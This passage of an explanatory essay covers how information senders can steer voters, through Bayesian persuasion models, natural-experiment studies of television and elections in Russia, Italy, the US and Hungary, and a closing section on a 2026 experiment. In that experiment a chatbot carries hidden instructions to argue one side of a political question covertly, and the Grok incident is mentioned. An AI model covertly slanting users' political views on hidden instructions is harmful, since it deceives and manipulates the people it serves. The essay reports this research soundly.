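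Schoenebeck and Tao note that voters in Feddersen and Pesendorfer's model would also have to solve a complicated integral to find the two cut-off points, and be confident that everybody else was doing the same. Han and colleagues suggest holding a poll before the vote. In the virus example, about 90 per cent of people would report having heard that the risk was high if the virus was dangerous, and about 60 per cent if it was mild. Everyone could then work out the truth from the total and vote accordingly.

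A poll would not have helped the quarry town. Strategic voting can combine clues scattered among voters, but the 90 residents had no clues about the water.

### Bayesian persuasion

The models so far take voters' information as given. In 2011, the economists Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow asked what happens when someone with a stake in the decision designs that information. In their theory, called Bayesian persuasion, a sender commits in advance to a rule for releasing information. The audience knows the rule and what the sender wants. It uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to draw the correct conclusion from each message.

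Suppose that a company proposes 100 quarries, of which 40 would be safe, and that one official decides on each. She approves a quarry only if it is at least as likely to be safe as unsafe, so without more information she would reject them all. The company designs a test that passes all 40 safe quarries and 40 of the 60 unsafe ones. A quarry that passes has an even chance of being safe, so the official approves all 80 that pass, even though she knows exactly how the test works and that half of the 80 are unsafe. If the test passed every quarry, she would learn nothing from it and would reject them all.

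If a safe quarry does as much good as an unsafe one does harm, she is no worse off than if she had rejected all 100. A person deciding alone can ignore any message that doesn't help her, so a sender cannot make her worse off on average if she knows the sender's rule. A majority does not have this protection, because each voter is also affected by how the others respond to the message.

### A platform that makes the majority wrong

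*Social Media and Democracy* (Gradwohl, Heller and Hillman, 2022) applies this theory to a social media platform that wants voters to choose option A over option B, whichever is better. The two options are equally likely to be the better one, and each voter has her own information, which is right 55 per cent of the time. Without the platform, Condorcet's theorem would apply, and a large electorate would almost certainly choose correctly.

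The platform sends each voter a private message under a rule that everyone knows. If A is better, everybody receives the message "A is better". If B is better, each voter separately has a 30 per cent chance of receiving "B is better" and a 70 per cent chance of receiving "A is better". The example then works as follows:

1. A voter who receives "B is better" knows that it is true, because the platform never sends that message when A is better. She votes for B.
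2. A voter who already leaned towards A and receives "A is better" becomes more confident in A. Her estimate of the chance that A is better rises from 55 per cent to 0.55 ÷ (0.55 + 0.7 × 0.45), or 64 per cent.
3. A voter who leaned towards B and receives "A is better" started with a 45 per cent chance that A was better. Her estimate rises to 0.45 ÷ (0.45 + 0.7 × 0.55), or 54 per cent, so she also votes for A.
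4. Everyone therefore votes as her message suggests. If B is better, a voter deciding alone would be right 30 per cent of the time.
5. In a large electorate, about 30 per cent of people vote for B and 70 per cent for A. When B is better, the majority is always wrong.

The platform's messages raise each voter's average chance of being right from 55 to 65 per cent. She is now always right when A is better, and right 30 per cent of the time when B is better. But the majority, which used to be almost always right, is now right only half the time. Voters' mistakes used to be scattered and cancelled out, but now they all favour A.

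This bears on whether a group's decision can fail to be its own even when each member's decision is her own. Pham, Rubel and Castro looked for such a case in an assembly that voted down a clinic because of rumours, but its members were mistaken about one another. The platform's users know what the platform wants and how it chooses its messages, so its influence is not hidden from them. Each user has good reason to consider the messages, because doing so makes her vote more accurate. If she later learned that B was better, she could regret her vote without feeling that anyone had tricked her. Even so, the platform has decided the election, because A wins whatever the facts are.

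### How well informed voters must be to resist

The platform can do this only to people who are not very sure of what they know. Under a rule like the 70/30 one, the message "A is better" has to persuade voters who leaned towards B, and it stops persuading them if the platform sends it too often when B is better. If voters' own information is right with probability q, the platform can send that message to at most a fraction (1 − q)/q of voters when B is better. It needs to reach at least half of them, so the method works only if q is no more than two-thirds.

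A more even-handed rule works on slightly better-informed voters. Suppose that the platform's messages, like the voters' own information, are right with probability q whichever option is better. A voter whose information and message conflict is then exactly undecided, so the platform can win her vote for A by tilting its rule very slightly. Only people whose information and message both point to B will vote for it. When B is better, their share is q², so A wins as long as q² is no more than half, which means q can be at most √2/2, or about 71 per cent. Gradwohl and colleagues proved that if every voter's own information is more accurate than this, no rule of this kind can change the result.

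If the platform also knows which way each voter leans, it can send messages only to B's supporters, which raises the limit to 75 per cent. An electorate that mixes well-informed and poorly informed voters can be harder to steer. When the better-informed voters are right 70 per cent of the time, the platform may succeed if almost everyone belongs to the same group, but fail if there are plenty of both, because no single rule then suits both groups.

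Given these limits, an advantage like the quarry owners' seems most dangerous on technical questions. Residents could easily be right more than 71 per cent of the time about whether lorries would pass their houses, but not about how a quarry would affect the groundwater.

### Sending messages against its own aim

Gradwohl and colleagues show that checking which side a platform's false messages favour can give the wrong answer about the platform's bias. In another of their examples, voters' own information is again right 55 per cent of the time, but the platform uses a different rule. When A is better, it sends "A is better" to 53 per cent of voters and "B is better" to 47 per cent. When B is better, it sends "B is better" to 57 per cent and "A is better" to 43 per cent. It therefore sends slightly more false messages in favour of B than in favour of A. The table shows what happens when B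 is better.

| Voter's own information | Platform's message | Her estimate that A is better | Her vote | Share of voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favours A | "A is better" | 60% | A | 19% |
| Favours A | "B is better" | 50.2% | A | 26% |
| Favours B | "A is better" | 50.2% | A | 24% |
| Favours B | "B is better" | 40% | B | 31% |

A wins by 69 per cent to 31. Because the platform sends "A is better" less often, that message is more persuasive, just enough to win over people who leaned towards B. The more common message, "B is better", is slightly too weak to win over people who leaned towards A.

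When voters' information is right 55 per cent of the time, the platform can use either this rule or the 70/30 one. If it is right between 67 and 71 per cent of the time and all voters are equally well informed, no rule biased towards A will work, but an even-handed one will. In some electorates where people differ modestly in how much they know, the platform can win only with a rule biased towards B.

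A regulator who counted false posts could therefore conclude that the platform favoured B. But the margins in this example are so fine that people at 50.2 per cent might vote the other way if they misjudged the platform's rule by a percentage point or two, so a real platform would take a considerable risk by relying on such a rule.

### A true public message that leaves everyone worse off

A newspaper or television station sends the same message to everybody, which limits its influence over voters who know its rule. If a newspaper used the 70/30 rule and B was better, there would be a 30 per cent chance that everyone would read "B is better" and vote for it, so the majority would be right as often as a lone voter. Gradwohl and colleagues show that a public sender can always improve the odds for its favourite but can never guarantee the result, whereas a private sender either guarantees the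 result or has no effect on it.

A public message can still do serious harm when voters want different things. *Persuading Voters* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) describes a politician who wants a proposal passed and chooses how to test it. Everyone sees the result, and then the majority decides.

The simplest example has three voters, Ann, Ben and Carla. The proposal will make one of them 1.1 units better off and each of the others 1 unit worse off, and nobody knows who will gain. On average, each voter can expect (1.1 − 1 − 1) ÷ 3, a loss of 0.3 units, so all three would vote against. If a test identified who would gain, the other two would still vote the proposal down.

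The politician instead chooses a test that identifies one of the two losers at random. If it identifies Carla, Ann and Ben each have an even chance of being the winner, so each can expect to gain (1.1 − 1) ÷ 2 = 0.05 units. They vote in favour, and the proposal passes by two votes to one. It passes in the same way whichever loser the test identifies, so before the test each of the three can expect to lose 0.3 units.

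The test never gives a false result, and nobody draws a wrong conclusion from it. The politician gets her way by choosing which part of the truth to reveal, much as the quarry owners did when their newspaper accurately reported the jobs. An informed majority would have rejected the proposal, but a true message led the majority to approve it.

Alonso and Câmara proved that, under simple majority rule, a politician who designs the test in her own interest never leaves a majority better off than having no test would. She can leave a majority worse off even when all the voters would agree if they knew all the facts, because they may differ over how much risk to accept when they know only some of the facts. If the voters are Ann, Ben and Carla, a test can produce one result that persuades Ann and Carla and another that persuades Ben and Carla.

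They suggest requiring more than a simple majority. If the proposal needed all three votes, the politician would have to persuade everyone at once and could not play one pair off against another. If voters agree about which circumstances make a proposal better or worse, and a simple majority would have rejected it without a test, then a majority of voters would do at least as well under any supermajority rule as under simple majority. But a higher threshold can also block good proposals, and while a town can require a two-thirds vote to approve a quarry, a country can hardly require one to choose between two presidential candidates.

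Voters might do better still by agreeing to reject any proposal that has not had a full and honest test. But Alonso and Câmara point out that voters would be tempted to break the agreement. Once a partial test has persuaded a majority that they will probably gain, that majority will want to vote yes. The minority would find it hard to prove in court that the test was not informative enough.

### What the results depend on

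These models show what a sender could do under certain assumptions, not how often anyone does it. Some of the assumptions overstate the power of real propagandists, and others understate it.

The most important assumption is that there is only one sender. Gradwohl and colleagues defend this by saying that people join the platform their friends already use, which tends to create monopolies. But most users of a social media platform can also watch television and talk to their neighbours. In the model, everything they learn elsewhere counts as their own information, and the platform loses its power once that information is right more than about 71 per cent of the time. In the quarry town, a single resident could have ended the owners' control by copying the study and handing it out.

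A second sender may not tell the truth, however. In a model by Grunewald, Klümper and Kräkel (2024), rival candidates both manipulate public information about themselves, and some voters take it at face value. Voters still choose worse candidates as a result. This counts against Ingham's suggestion that the influence of rival parties may cancel out. Competition helps most when one competitor gains by revealing the missing fact.

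These models also assume commitment. The official deciding on quarries trusts the test only because the company cannot change it after seeing the results. A platform's algorithm is arguably a commitment of this kind, since it applies one rule to millions of people. Gradwohl and colleagues add that a platform whose rule already gets A elected every time has nothing to gain by breaking it. The assumption is less plausible for a newspaper editor who decides each evening what to print. If readers suspect that he would print "A is better" whatever the facts, they will ignore the claim.

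Gradwohl and colleagues also assume that people vote for whatever they think is best, without considering whether their vote will be decisive. If a large electorate consists of strategic voters, who do consider this, separate private messages like those in the 70/30 example have no effect on the result. But *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2025) proves that a sender can get strategic voters to elect anything if the messages are private and correlated.

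Suppose the sender wants the wrong option to win. Nearly always, the sender gives every voter a true message. On rare occasions, which voters cannot recognise, the sender gives almost everyone an empty message and a few people a false one. A strategic voter who receives a non-empty message reasons that her vote matters only if the result is close, which would happen only on one of those rare occasions. Her message would then be false, so she votes against it. Other voters reason the same way, and together they reject a message that is nearly always true.

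In one numerical example, Heese and Lauermann find that a sender could get a group of 11 people to choose the sender's favourite option 93 per cent of the time. In another, with 199 voters, the method almost always works even if 40 per cent of them do not think strategically. The method also requires hardly any commitment from the sender. But the same messages allow another equilibrium in which the voters choose correctly, and the theory does not guarantee which one they will end up in. Few people also seem likely to vote against what they have just learned because they are imagining that the vote is tied. Gradwohl and colleagues cite studies that found most voters are not strategic in most elections, so their model is the better guide to ordinary electorates.

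Nearly all these models assume that voters know the sender's rule, which makes them harder to mislead. The quarry town's residents thought the paper would report any danger, so its silence reassured them. If they had known that the owners would hide any damaging study, they would have realised that the silence was no evidence either way about the water. The 71 per cent limit therefore applies to careful voters who know the sender's rule, and a sender whom voters wrongly trust may be able to mislead people who are better informed than that.

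## Elections held under media control

Models can show how much a biased channel could influence voters, but a real channel's influence is harder to measure because people choose what they watch. If viewers of a government channel mostly vote for the government, the channel may have persuaded them, or they may have tuned in because they already agreed with it.

Economists get round this by looking for cases in which something other than politics decided who could watch. Suppose two similar towns lie on either side of a hill, and only one can receive a new channel. If they voted alike before the channel arrived and differently afterwards, the channel probably caused the difference. Researchers call this a natural experiment because access to the channel was roughly random, as if they had drawn lots. The method can mislead if the broadcaster put its transmitters where it expected a friendly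 audience, or if the towns differ in some other way that affects how people vote.

### NTV and the Russian election of 1999

When Russians elected a new parliament in December 1999, the privately owned NTV was the only national television channel independent of the government. About three-quarters of the population could receive it. According to *The Effect of Independent Online Media in an Autocracy* (Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues, 2022), NTV campaigned openly against Unity, the party that backed Vladimir Putin. It supported three opposition parties, one centrist and two liberal.

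The main study of NTV's influence is *Media and Political Persuasion* (Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya, 2011). It found that access to the channel reduced Unity's vote by 8.9 percentage points, raised the combined vote of the main opposition parties by 6.3 points and cut turnout by 3.8 points.

In the study's appendix, Enikolopov and colleagues divide some 2,300 local areas into two halves by how likely people were to be able to receive NTV. Unity averaged 30.4 per cent of the vote in the half with poor reception and 25.6 per cent in the half with good reception. But the areas with good reception also had, on average, more than twice the population and lower unemployment, and they had given the liberal parties more votes in 1995, when hardly anyone watched NTV. The researchers adjusted for such differences and argued that the remaining variation in reception was close to random.

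The 1995 results give some support to this. The main pro-government party of the time won 8.3 per cent in the areas that would later have poor reception and 8.5 per cent in the others, so there was no sign that the second group was already hostile to the government. A survey of how individuals voted in 1995 gives only weak support. Their votes had no statistically significant relationship with NTV's later availability, but the analysis included only 552 people. The estimated difference in the pro-government party's vote was 9 points, with a standard error (a measure of imprecision) of 13, so the analysis could easily have missed an existing difference as large as NTV's effect.

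Many voters were also undecided or willing to change their minds, which may help explain why one channel mattered so much. In a survey a month before the election, 11 per cent intended to vote for Unity. Afterwards, 28 per cent said they had voted for it.

### How many viewers NTV persuaded

An 8.9-point fall does not mean that NTV persuaded 8.9 per cent of its viewers. The persuasion rate, as DellaVigna and Gentzkow, in *Persuasion*, define it, leaves out people who were already persuaded, and NTV could put someone off Unity only if she would otherwise have voted for it. For a message against a party, the appendix to the NTV study gives a formula that amounts to this:

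f = (z₀ − z₁) ÷ (z₀ × e)

Here z₀ and z₁ are the shares of all eligible voters who would support the party without and with the channel, and e is the extra share of people who watch because the channel is available. A message in favour of a party can only persuade people who would not have voted for it anyway, so the formula becomes (y₁ − y₀) ÷ ((1 − y₀) × e), where y₀ and y₁ are the shares who support that party without and with the channel.

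We can get a rough idea of the rates by combining the study's estimates with the official national results. The table shows what they imply for 1,000 eligible voters.

| | Without NTV | With NTV |
|---|---|---|
| People who vote | 647 | 609 |
| Votes for Unity | 194 | 128 |
| Votes for the three opposition parties | 149 | 179 |

Unity loses 66 of its 194 votes. If everyone who could receive NTV watched it, the channel put off 34 per cent of the people who would otherwise have voted for Unity. If only half watched, it put off 68 per cent of those who did. The opposition gains 30 votes from the 851 people who would not otherwise have supported it, a persuasion rate of about 3.5 per cent if everyone watched and 7 per cent if half did. NTV was therefore much more effective at turning people against Unity than at winning votes for the opposition.

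On the same figures, Unity would have won about 30 per cent of the national vote if nobody had been able to watch NTV. It actually won 23.3 per cent, behind the Communists' 24.3 per cent. If NTV made little difference to the Communists' vote, this one private channel may have decided which party came first.

The turnout estimate is less certain than the others. The official results suggest that NTV reduced turnout, but in a comparison of surveys from 1995 and 1999, people with access to NTV were more likely to say they had voted. People often claim to have voted when they haven't, so the official results deserve more weight. But if NTV did not reduce turnout, it dissuaded fewer people from voting for Unity than the table implies.

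### Why an earlier draft found a much smaller effect

In a March 2009 draft, Enikolopov and colleagues estimated that Unity's vote fell by only 2.5 points and that the opposition gained 2.1 points. Their 2010 draft already contained the estimates they later published.

The published article does not explain the change. The most likely reason is a better measure of who could watch. The 2009 draft compares areas with and without access, apparently based on whether an area had a transmitter. The later version estimates the probability that people in each area could receive the signal. Transmitters were a poor guide to reception, so the draft probably counted some people who could watch NTV as unable to. That would make the two groups more alike than they seemed and hide part of the channel's effect.

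The larger estimate is therefore more believable. But measuring access differently more than tripled the estimate, so it is not precise to a tenth of a point.

According to the draft, NTV also had less influence on people who knew more about politics or had other sources of political news, and more on retired people, who watch more television. This fits the model by Gradwohl and colleagues, in which a platform can steer only voters whose own information is fairly poor.

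After Putin became president in 2000, the state gas monopoly Gazprom took over NTV, which then became reliably pro-government. In the 2003 election, the average vote for the ruling party, United Russia, was 42.0 per cent in the areas with poor reception and 39.4 per cent in the others. The gap had narrowed from 4.8 points to 2.6, as we would expect if NTV's earlier hostile coverage had caused part of it, but the ruling party and much else had also changed.

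### TV Rain and the Russian election of 2016

By 2016, TV Rain was the only independent television news channel left in Russia. Cable companies had dropped it two years earlier under government pressure, and it survived online behind a paywall with an average audience of about 40,000. Because the channel could give free access to anyone it chose, Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues were able to give out access at random before the 2016 parliamentary election.

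In the first experiment, everyone in 15 of 42 medium-sized cities could watch free for a month, and the offer was advertised on VKontakte, Russia's largest social network. On average, this had no significant effect on the vote for United Russia. But the party gained votes in districts where more than 20 per cent of registered voters had supported it in 2011, and lost votes where fewer than 11 per cent had.

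Watching TV Rain seems unlikely to have caused these changes. On a typical day before the experiment, about 1.1 per cent of residents visited the channel's website, and the campaign raised the number of pages viewed by 11 per cent. That is roughly one extra visitor a day for every 800 residents. Yet the estimates imply that in a district where United Russia had won 20 per cent in 2011, the party gained about three votes for every 100 registered voters. The advertisements and the arguments beneath them may have affected people who never watched the channel. The study also covered only 15 cities, and some had ballot fraud, which the researchers tried to allow for.

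In the second experiment, interviewers telephoned 1,211 internet users in other cities, asked how they planned to vote, and gave two-thirds of them a code for a free month of TV Rain. After the election, 483 of them agreed to a second interview. Among those who got news from social media, the offer made people who had planned to vote for United Russia about a third more likely to do so. Among those who relied on traditional media, it reduced the vote for United Russia by 25 percentage points, regardless of how they had planned to vote.

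That second figure is too large to be the effect of watching the channel. Only about 14 per cent of the people who received a code started watching, so even if all of them had abandoned United Russia, its vote would have fallen by about 14 points. The rest may be chance, since the estimate comes from about 190 people. Some may also have been reluctant to say they had voted for the government when the interviewer had given them access to an opposition channel.

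The two experiments are better evidence that people react differently to the same channel than of how strongly they react. Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues suggest that government supporters found ready answers on social media to what they saw on TV Rain, or saw warnings there that their party was under threat. This might explain why Russia's rulers tolerated some independent news online for years while keeping tight control of television. TV Rain mostly reached people who went looking for it, while NTV had reached people who just turned on the television. The government closed nearly all the remaining independent outlets in March 2022, after the invasion of Ukraine, so it evidently thought they could do harm in wartime.

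### Fox News, Italian television and German radio

Jun and Lee note that Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan introduced the persuasion rate and applied it to Fox News, a conservative American channel. Local cable companies had added Fox News in some towns before others. In the 2000 presidential election, the Republican vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more in towns that had the channel. This implies that Fox News persuaded between 3 and 28 per cent of its viewers to vote Republican. The range is wide because the estimate depends on who counts as a viewer. Including occasional viewers makes the audience larger, so the same number of changed votes is a much smaller share of it.

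*Bias in Cable News* (2017), by Martin and Yurukoglu, avoids part of this problem by using channel numbers. Cable customers watched more Fox News where it had a lower channel number, and the number was unrelated to how conservative an area was. The cable number made no difference to how much Fox News local satellite customers watched, since they had a different list of channels. This suggests that the channel number itself caused the extra viewing. Martin and Yurukoglu estimate that each additional two and a half minutes of Fox News a week raised the Republican vote share among these viewers by 0.3 percentage points.

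In Italy, Silvio Berlusconi was a leading politician and owned the largest private television group, and as prime minister he also had influence over the state channels. The switch to digital television gave viewers many new channels, but on different dates in different places. In the northern region of Piedmont, western towns switched in autumn 2009 and eastern towns a year later, so only the western towns had the new channels when the region voted in March 2010. The vote share of the candidate Berlusconi backed fell by 5.5 to 7.5 percentage points in those towns. According to an early estimate, at least 30 per cent of the former Berlusconi supporters and non-voters who watched the new channels changed how they voted.

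Barone, D'Acunto and Narciso (2015) found that the fall was largest in towns with older and less educated voters. They think the best explanation is that these voters had not fully allowed for the bias in the channels they used to watch. Viewers might have changed their minds because they learned something from the new channels, or because they watched the old ones less.

Maja Adena and colleagues found that German radio slowed the Nazis' growth while the Weimar government controlled political broadcasts, but helped the Nazis in the election of March 1933, after Hitler had become chancellor. According to Enikolopov, Rochlitz and colleagues, Adena's team also found that the Nazis' antisemitic broadcasts in the 1930s worked where antisemitism had long been common but backfired where it had been rare.

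The effects in Russia and Italy are much larger than the effect of Fox News on the American vote. Some economists think this is because a new outlet matters more where one side controls most of the others. Fox News joined a crowded market, while NTV was the only national alternative to state television. But the studies also cover different kinds of elections and audiences, so we cannot be sure that media control explains the difference.

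### How Hungary's government captured the media

Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026 and won two-thirds of the seats in parliament four times in a row. Many researchers describe his government as an informational autocracy. Political Capital, a research institute in Budapest, explains that an informational autocracy relies less on violence and mass repression than on persuasion and control of the media. Such a government holds elections, but it tries to convince people that it is competent and popular and that nobody else could realistically govern.

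Fidesz built its control of the media mainly with money. Its allies owned the commercial channel TV2, the news channel HírTV, two large radio stations, many local newspapers and several of the main news websites. According to the Reuters Institute's *Hungary* (2026), these outlets often depended on state advertising, a hidden subsidy. The number of foreign media companies in Hungary fell from 57 in 2010 to 17 by April 2026. In 2025, a pro-government group bought Blikk, the most popular newspaper, from its Swiss owner.

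The government also controlled public television. Opposition politicians received less than 5 per cent of the airtime in its main evening news between February and December 2025. The coverage of Péter Magyar, who led the opposition party Tisza, was mostly negative.

The Reuters Institute puts the government's share of "the media" at over 80 per cent, the most advanced media capture in the European Union. It does not specify whether this means 80 per cent of outlets, audiences or revenue, and these could differ widely. For example, a government could control most of a country's outlets but reach few people if those outlets were village newsletters.

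Media capture in Hungary was incomplete. The commercial channel RTL remained foreign-owned, and independent news sites such as Telex and 444 kept publishing. When Fidesz proposed a law in 2025 to fine or ban organisations that received foreign money, readers responded with record donations. Hungarians can give 1 per cent of their income tax to a civic group, and Telex and the YouTube channel Partizán received more of these donations than any other group in the country.

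### The election of April 2026

In the election of 12 April 2026, Tisza won 55.8 per cent of the domestic party-list vote and Fidesz won 36.3 per cent. Tisza took 141 of the 199 seats, more than the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. Turnout was 77.8 per cent, the highest ever.

Fidesz built its campaign around the claim that Ukraine and its Western allies were trying to drag Hungary into the war with Russia, and that Tisza would help them. An AI-generated video on Fidesz's Facebook page showed a little girl waiting for her father, and then soldiers capturing and executing him. A new company run by a Fidesz ally also paid for AI-generated videos attacking Magyar. YouTube and Facebook showed these videos an estimated 650 million times, or about 68 times for every person in the country.

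In a survey by Political Capital, 62 per cent of Hungarians rejected the claim about the war, although 78 per cent of government supporters accepted it. In another survey, the share who saw an immediate threat of war fell from 46 per cent in 2025 to 29 per cent in 2026.

Controlling the media may still have helped Fidesz. It lost by 19.5 points, so media control could have gained it as many votes as NTV's campaign took from Unity in 1999 without preventing its defeat. Nobody can know how Hungary's 2026 election would have gone with a free press.

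### Why media capture did not save Fidesz

Magyar could reach voters without television, through Facebook. His 50 most popular posts there in the two months to mid-March drew 4.8 million reactions, comments and shares, compared with 2.8 million for Orbán's. In the last week of the campaign, Fidesz politicians posted about two and a half times as much as Tisza's but received 3.5 million fewer reactions. A candidate who is already popular will get more reactions, so these figures don't show how many votes the posts won.

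Fidesz also lost its advantage in advertising. Its side had paid for 87 per cent of the political advertisements on Google and Meta before both companies stopped carrying them in the European Union in autumn 2025. Political Capital thinks this made the contest much more even. But by June 2025, months before the ban, 53 per cent of Hungarians considered Magyar competent to be prime minister, compared with 44 per cent for Orbán, and more people expected Tisza to win than Fidesz. The ban may have made it harder for Fidesz to recover, but it cannot have caused the original loss of support.

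Loss of credibility is a better explanation, though it is difficult to separate from loss of support. Orbán had won in 2022 by promising to keep Hungary out of the war, so voters had believed a similar message before. By 2026, only 17 per cent of Hungarians trusted the news in general, the lowest figure among the 48 markets the Reuters Institute surveyed. The least trusted outlets were those that backed the government. A week before the election, an explosive device was found near a gas pipeline in Serbia that supplied Hungary, and most undecided voters thought the incident had been staged.

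Distrust of this kind could have turned people against Fidesz. They could also have turned against Fidesz for other reasons and become distrustful afterwards, since people are quick to disbelieve a party they no longer like. Surveys taken at a single moment cannot show which came first.

Political Capital also credits advance warnings. Magyar predicted smears before they appeared, and journalists exposed Russian attempts to influence the vote. Reports of leaked conversations between the Hungarian and Russian foreign ministers made Orbán, who had always promised to defend the country's sovereignty, look dependent on Moscow. Psychologists have found that warning people about a misleading technique can make them more resistant to it, but nobody tested whether these warnings changed votes. Political Capital lists itself among the organisations that gave them, so it is not a neutral judge of how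 well they worked.

The economy and public services probably mattered more than any campaign technique. Magyar talked about prices, corruption, hospitals and schools. Fidesz had little good to say about these subjects and dropped most of its messages about its own record. Schumpeter thought people have fairly definite wishes about things they know without a newspaper's help, which fits the Hungarian campaign well. Voters knew what food cost and how long they had waited for a doctor, but they could not check for themselves whether Ukraine was plotting to draw them into a war.

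Hardship alone does not explain the timing, because Fidesz had for years managed to blame domestic problems on Brussels, migrants or the financier George Soros. In 2024 a credible rival, Tisza, appeared. It won about 30 per cent in that year's European election, only three months after its creation, and voters who had disliked the government but thought it unbeatable now had an alternative. The most plausible account is that living standards and corruption gave people reasons to leave Fidesz, Tisza gave them another party to support, and social media allowed it to reach them. We cannot say how much each contributed, because they all occurred together in one country and one election.

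Fidesz may also have misled itself. Political Capital argues that its leaders did not see how much trouble they were in because polls by institutes close to the government kept predicting victory. A ruler who controls the news can lose a useful way of learning what voters think.

The result partly supports Ingham's view that voters stop trusting a party that abuses their trust. But it took sixteen years, and Fidesz made lasting decisions in that time.

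### Poor voters who stayed with Fidesz

Fidesz kept much of its support in the places where people had the most reason to complain about the economy. In *The Dependence Paradox*, Messing and Durst compared election results across Hungary's 3,155 towns and villages. Fidesz tended to do better where a larger share of residents had no more than eight years of schooling. Many of these places have ageing populations or large Roma communities, and inflation had hit them hard.

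One of the two explanations Messing and Durst offer is isolation from other news. Less educated people in these villages watched a lot of state television, and many had no other source of political information. Some came to believe that a Tisza government would send young Hungarians to the Ukrainian front. Tisza did especially well in the poor villages where its activists had managed to reach people.

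The other explanation is that voters depended on local patrons. Mayors and charities close to Fidesz distributed public works jobs, food, medicine, clothes and credit, and could ask for political support in return. On election day in a northern Hungarian village, Messing and Durst saw a local contractor outside the polling station with what was probably a list of voters, checking who had not yet voted. They also report that people drove to the sports field after voting and that money changed hands there.

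The distinction affects whether these votes were the voters' own. A woman who votes for Fidesz because she believes that Tisza will send her son to war is in much the same position as Ruth in the quarry town, and would disown the vote once she learned the truth. Another woman, who votes for Fidesz because the mayor might otherwise take away her job, may already know that the war story is false. Telling her the facts would not change her vote, but it might change if she trusted that the ballot was secret or had a job that did not depend on the mayor.

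There is also a case between the two, in which a voter may honestly prefer the mayor who has fed her family over a party from Budapest that promises reform. She is neither mistaken nor under threat, and her reason for voting is ordinary. We might object that the state left her nobody else to turn to, but this is a complaint about her circumstances, and it is less clear that her vote was not her own.

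Messing and Durst's evidence cannot show whether poor villages voted for Fidesz because residents were cut off from outside news or because they depended on the mayor's help. The two researchers compare whole villages, so they do not know which residents voted for Fidesz, and they describe their fieldwork as "sporadic". Tisza won some poor villages where civic groups had survived, and others where local business people were independent of the mayor. But these groups and business people could have brought in outside news or made residents less afraid of losing the mayor's help, so these exceptions do not show which mattered more either.

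A better test would compare village residents who had easy access to independent news with those who did not, in places where patrons had similar power. If Fidesz did equally well in both groups, isolation would matter less than Messing and Durst suppose. The change of government is unlikely to provide such a test, because it may alter public television and the mayors' power at about the same time.

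### Changed votes and votes that are not the voter's own

These studies measure how votes differ when people have access to a channel. Even if a channel changes an election result, none of them can establish that the result was not the people's decision, because both good and bad arguments change votes.

Many NTV viewers turned away from Unity. They may have done so because they learned facts that state television had kept from them, or because NTV misled them. If they learned facts, NTV brought the vote closer to the informed majority decision, and people without the channel lacked information they needed. If NTV misled them, it did what the quarry owners did. The 8.9-point figure is consistent with both explanations, so to choose between them we would need to know what NTV reported, how much of it was true and what viewers came to believe.

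Asking how people would have voted if nobody had intervened, as Goodin's putative will requires, does not help much. Viewers without NTV still had state television, which favoured Unity. Nobody in the study voted after watching only impartial news, so neither group shows how people would have voted if no one had tried to steer them.

NTV had less influence on people who knew more about politics. They may have been harder to fool or already known what NTV was telling everyone else, so this finding also does not show whether NTV misled or informed its viewers.

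These studies also measure averages over towns or regions. If Unity's vote in an area falls from 30 to 21 per cent, we do not know which residents changed their minds. Christman's test applies to particular people, and election results do not show how any of them came to hold their beliefs.

Natural experiments can also miss much of a government's control over the media. They depend on some places receiving a channel while others do not, or on places receiving it at different times. If a government controlled every outlet in every region from the same day, there would be nobody left to compare with. Media capture therefore becomes harder to measure this way as it becomes more complete.

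Slow changes in what people want are even harder to detect. Durante, Pinotti and Tesei observe that most research on television and voting looks at partisan news. Researchers can study an election held a few months after a new channel launches to see whether its news changed votes. They can't use the same method to see whether decades of broadcasting have changed what a country cares about, because people who can receive the new channel and people who can't may have grown up with the same programmes.

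To find out whether voters would stand by their choices, researchers have to question the same people before and after they learn something new. They can do this in experiments, by paying people to change their news source or telling them a fact their usual source left out.

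## Randomised experiments on hidden facts, one-sided news and persuasion

The newest large experiment on persuasion, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), tested something close to what the quarry owners did. The researchers gave voters a source of information to use every day and secretly slanted it towards one side.

### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

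A company with a popular AI chatbot could change the chatbot's instructions to steer millions of users. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, inserted claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and people soon noticed. Velez and colleagues wanted to know what a subtler effort could achieve.

The researchers built their own chatbot and recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to it, they randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot had hidden instructions to argue against the user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used the chatbot without those instructions.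 At the end, one of these two groups also had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their opinion.

The eight weeks of quiet argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations in the intended direction, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary.) If opinions follow a bell curve, a shift of 0.034 would move someone in the middle past about 1 per cent of people, and a shift of 0.36 would move her past about 14 per cent. The researchers also treated answers about a payment of $1,500 a month as votes in an imaginary referendum. The open conversation raised the vote for the chatbot's side by 21 percentage points. The hidden instructions raised it by 1 point, which is too small to distinguish from zero in a sample this size.

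The hidden instructions had little effect partly because people seldom gave the chatbot a chance to bring up basic income. It mentioned the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations. After five weeks, two-thirds of the group had not seen any mention of it, so the researchers added suggested topics and an economic news story to everyone's home screen. Even then, 40 per cent of the group never encountered the subject.

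The rarity of the arguments only partly explains the small effect, because even among people who received one, opinions moved by only an estimated 0.068 standard deviations. These arguments were brief asides in conversations about something else. In an earlier test, the researchers paid the same users to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had hidden instructions to present social media favourably to some of them. Those instructions moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, so hidden instructions can work when people are already paying attention to the subject.

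Users of the slanted chatbot were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary one to call their chatbot biased, and slightly less willing to go on using it. But participants knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive messages, so they may have been more alert to bias than people using a chatbot in everyday life.

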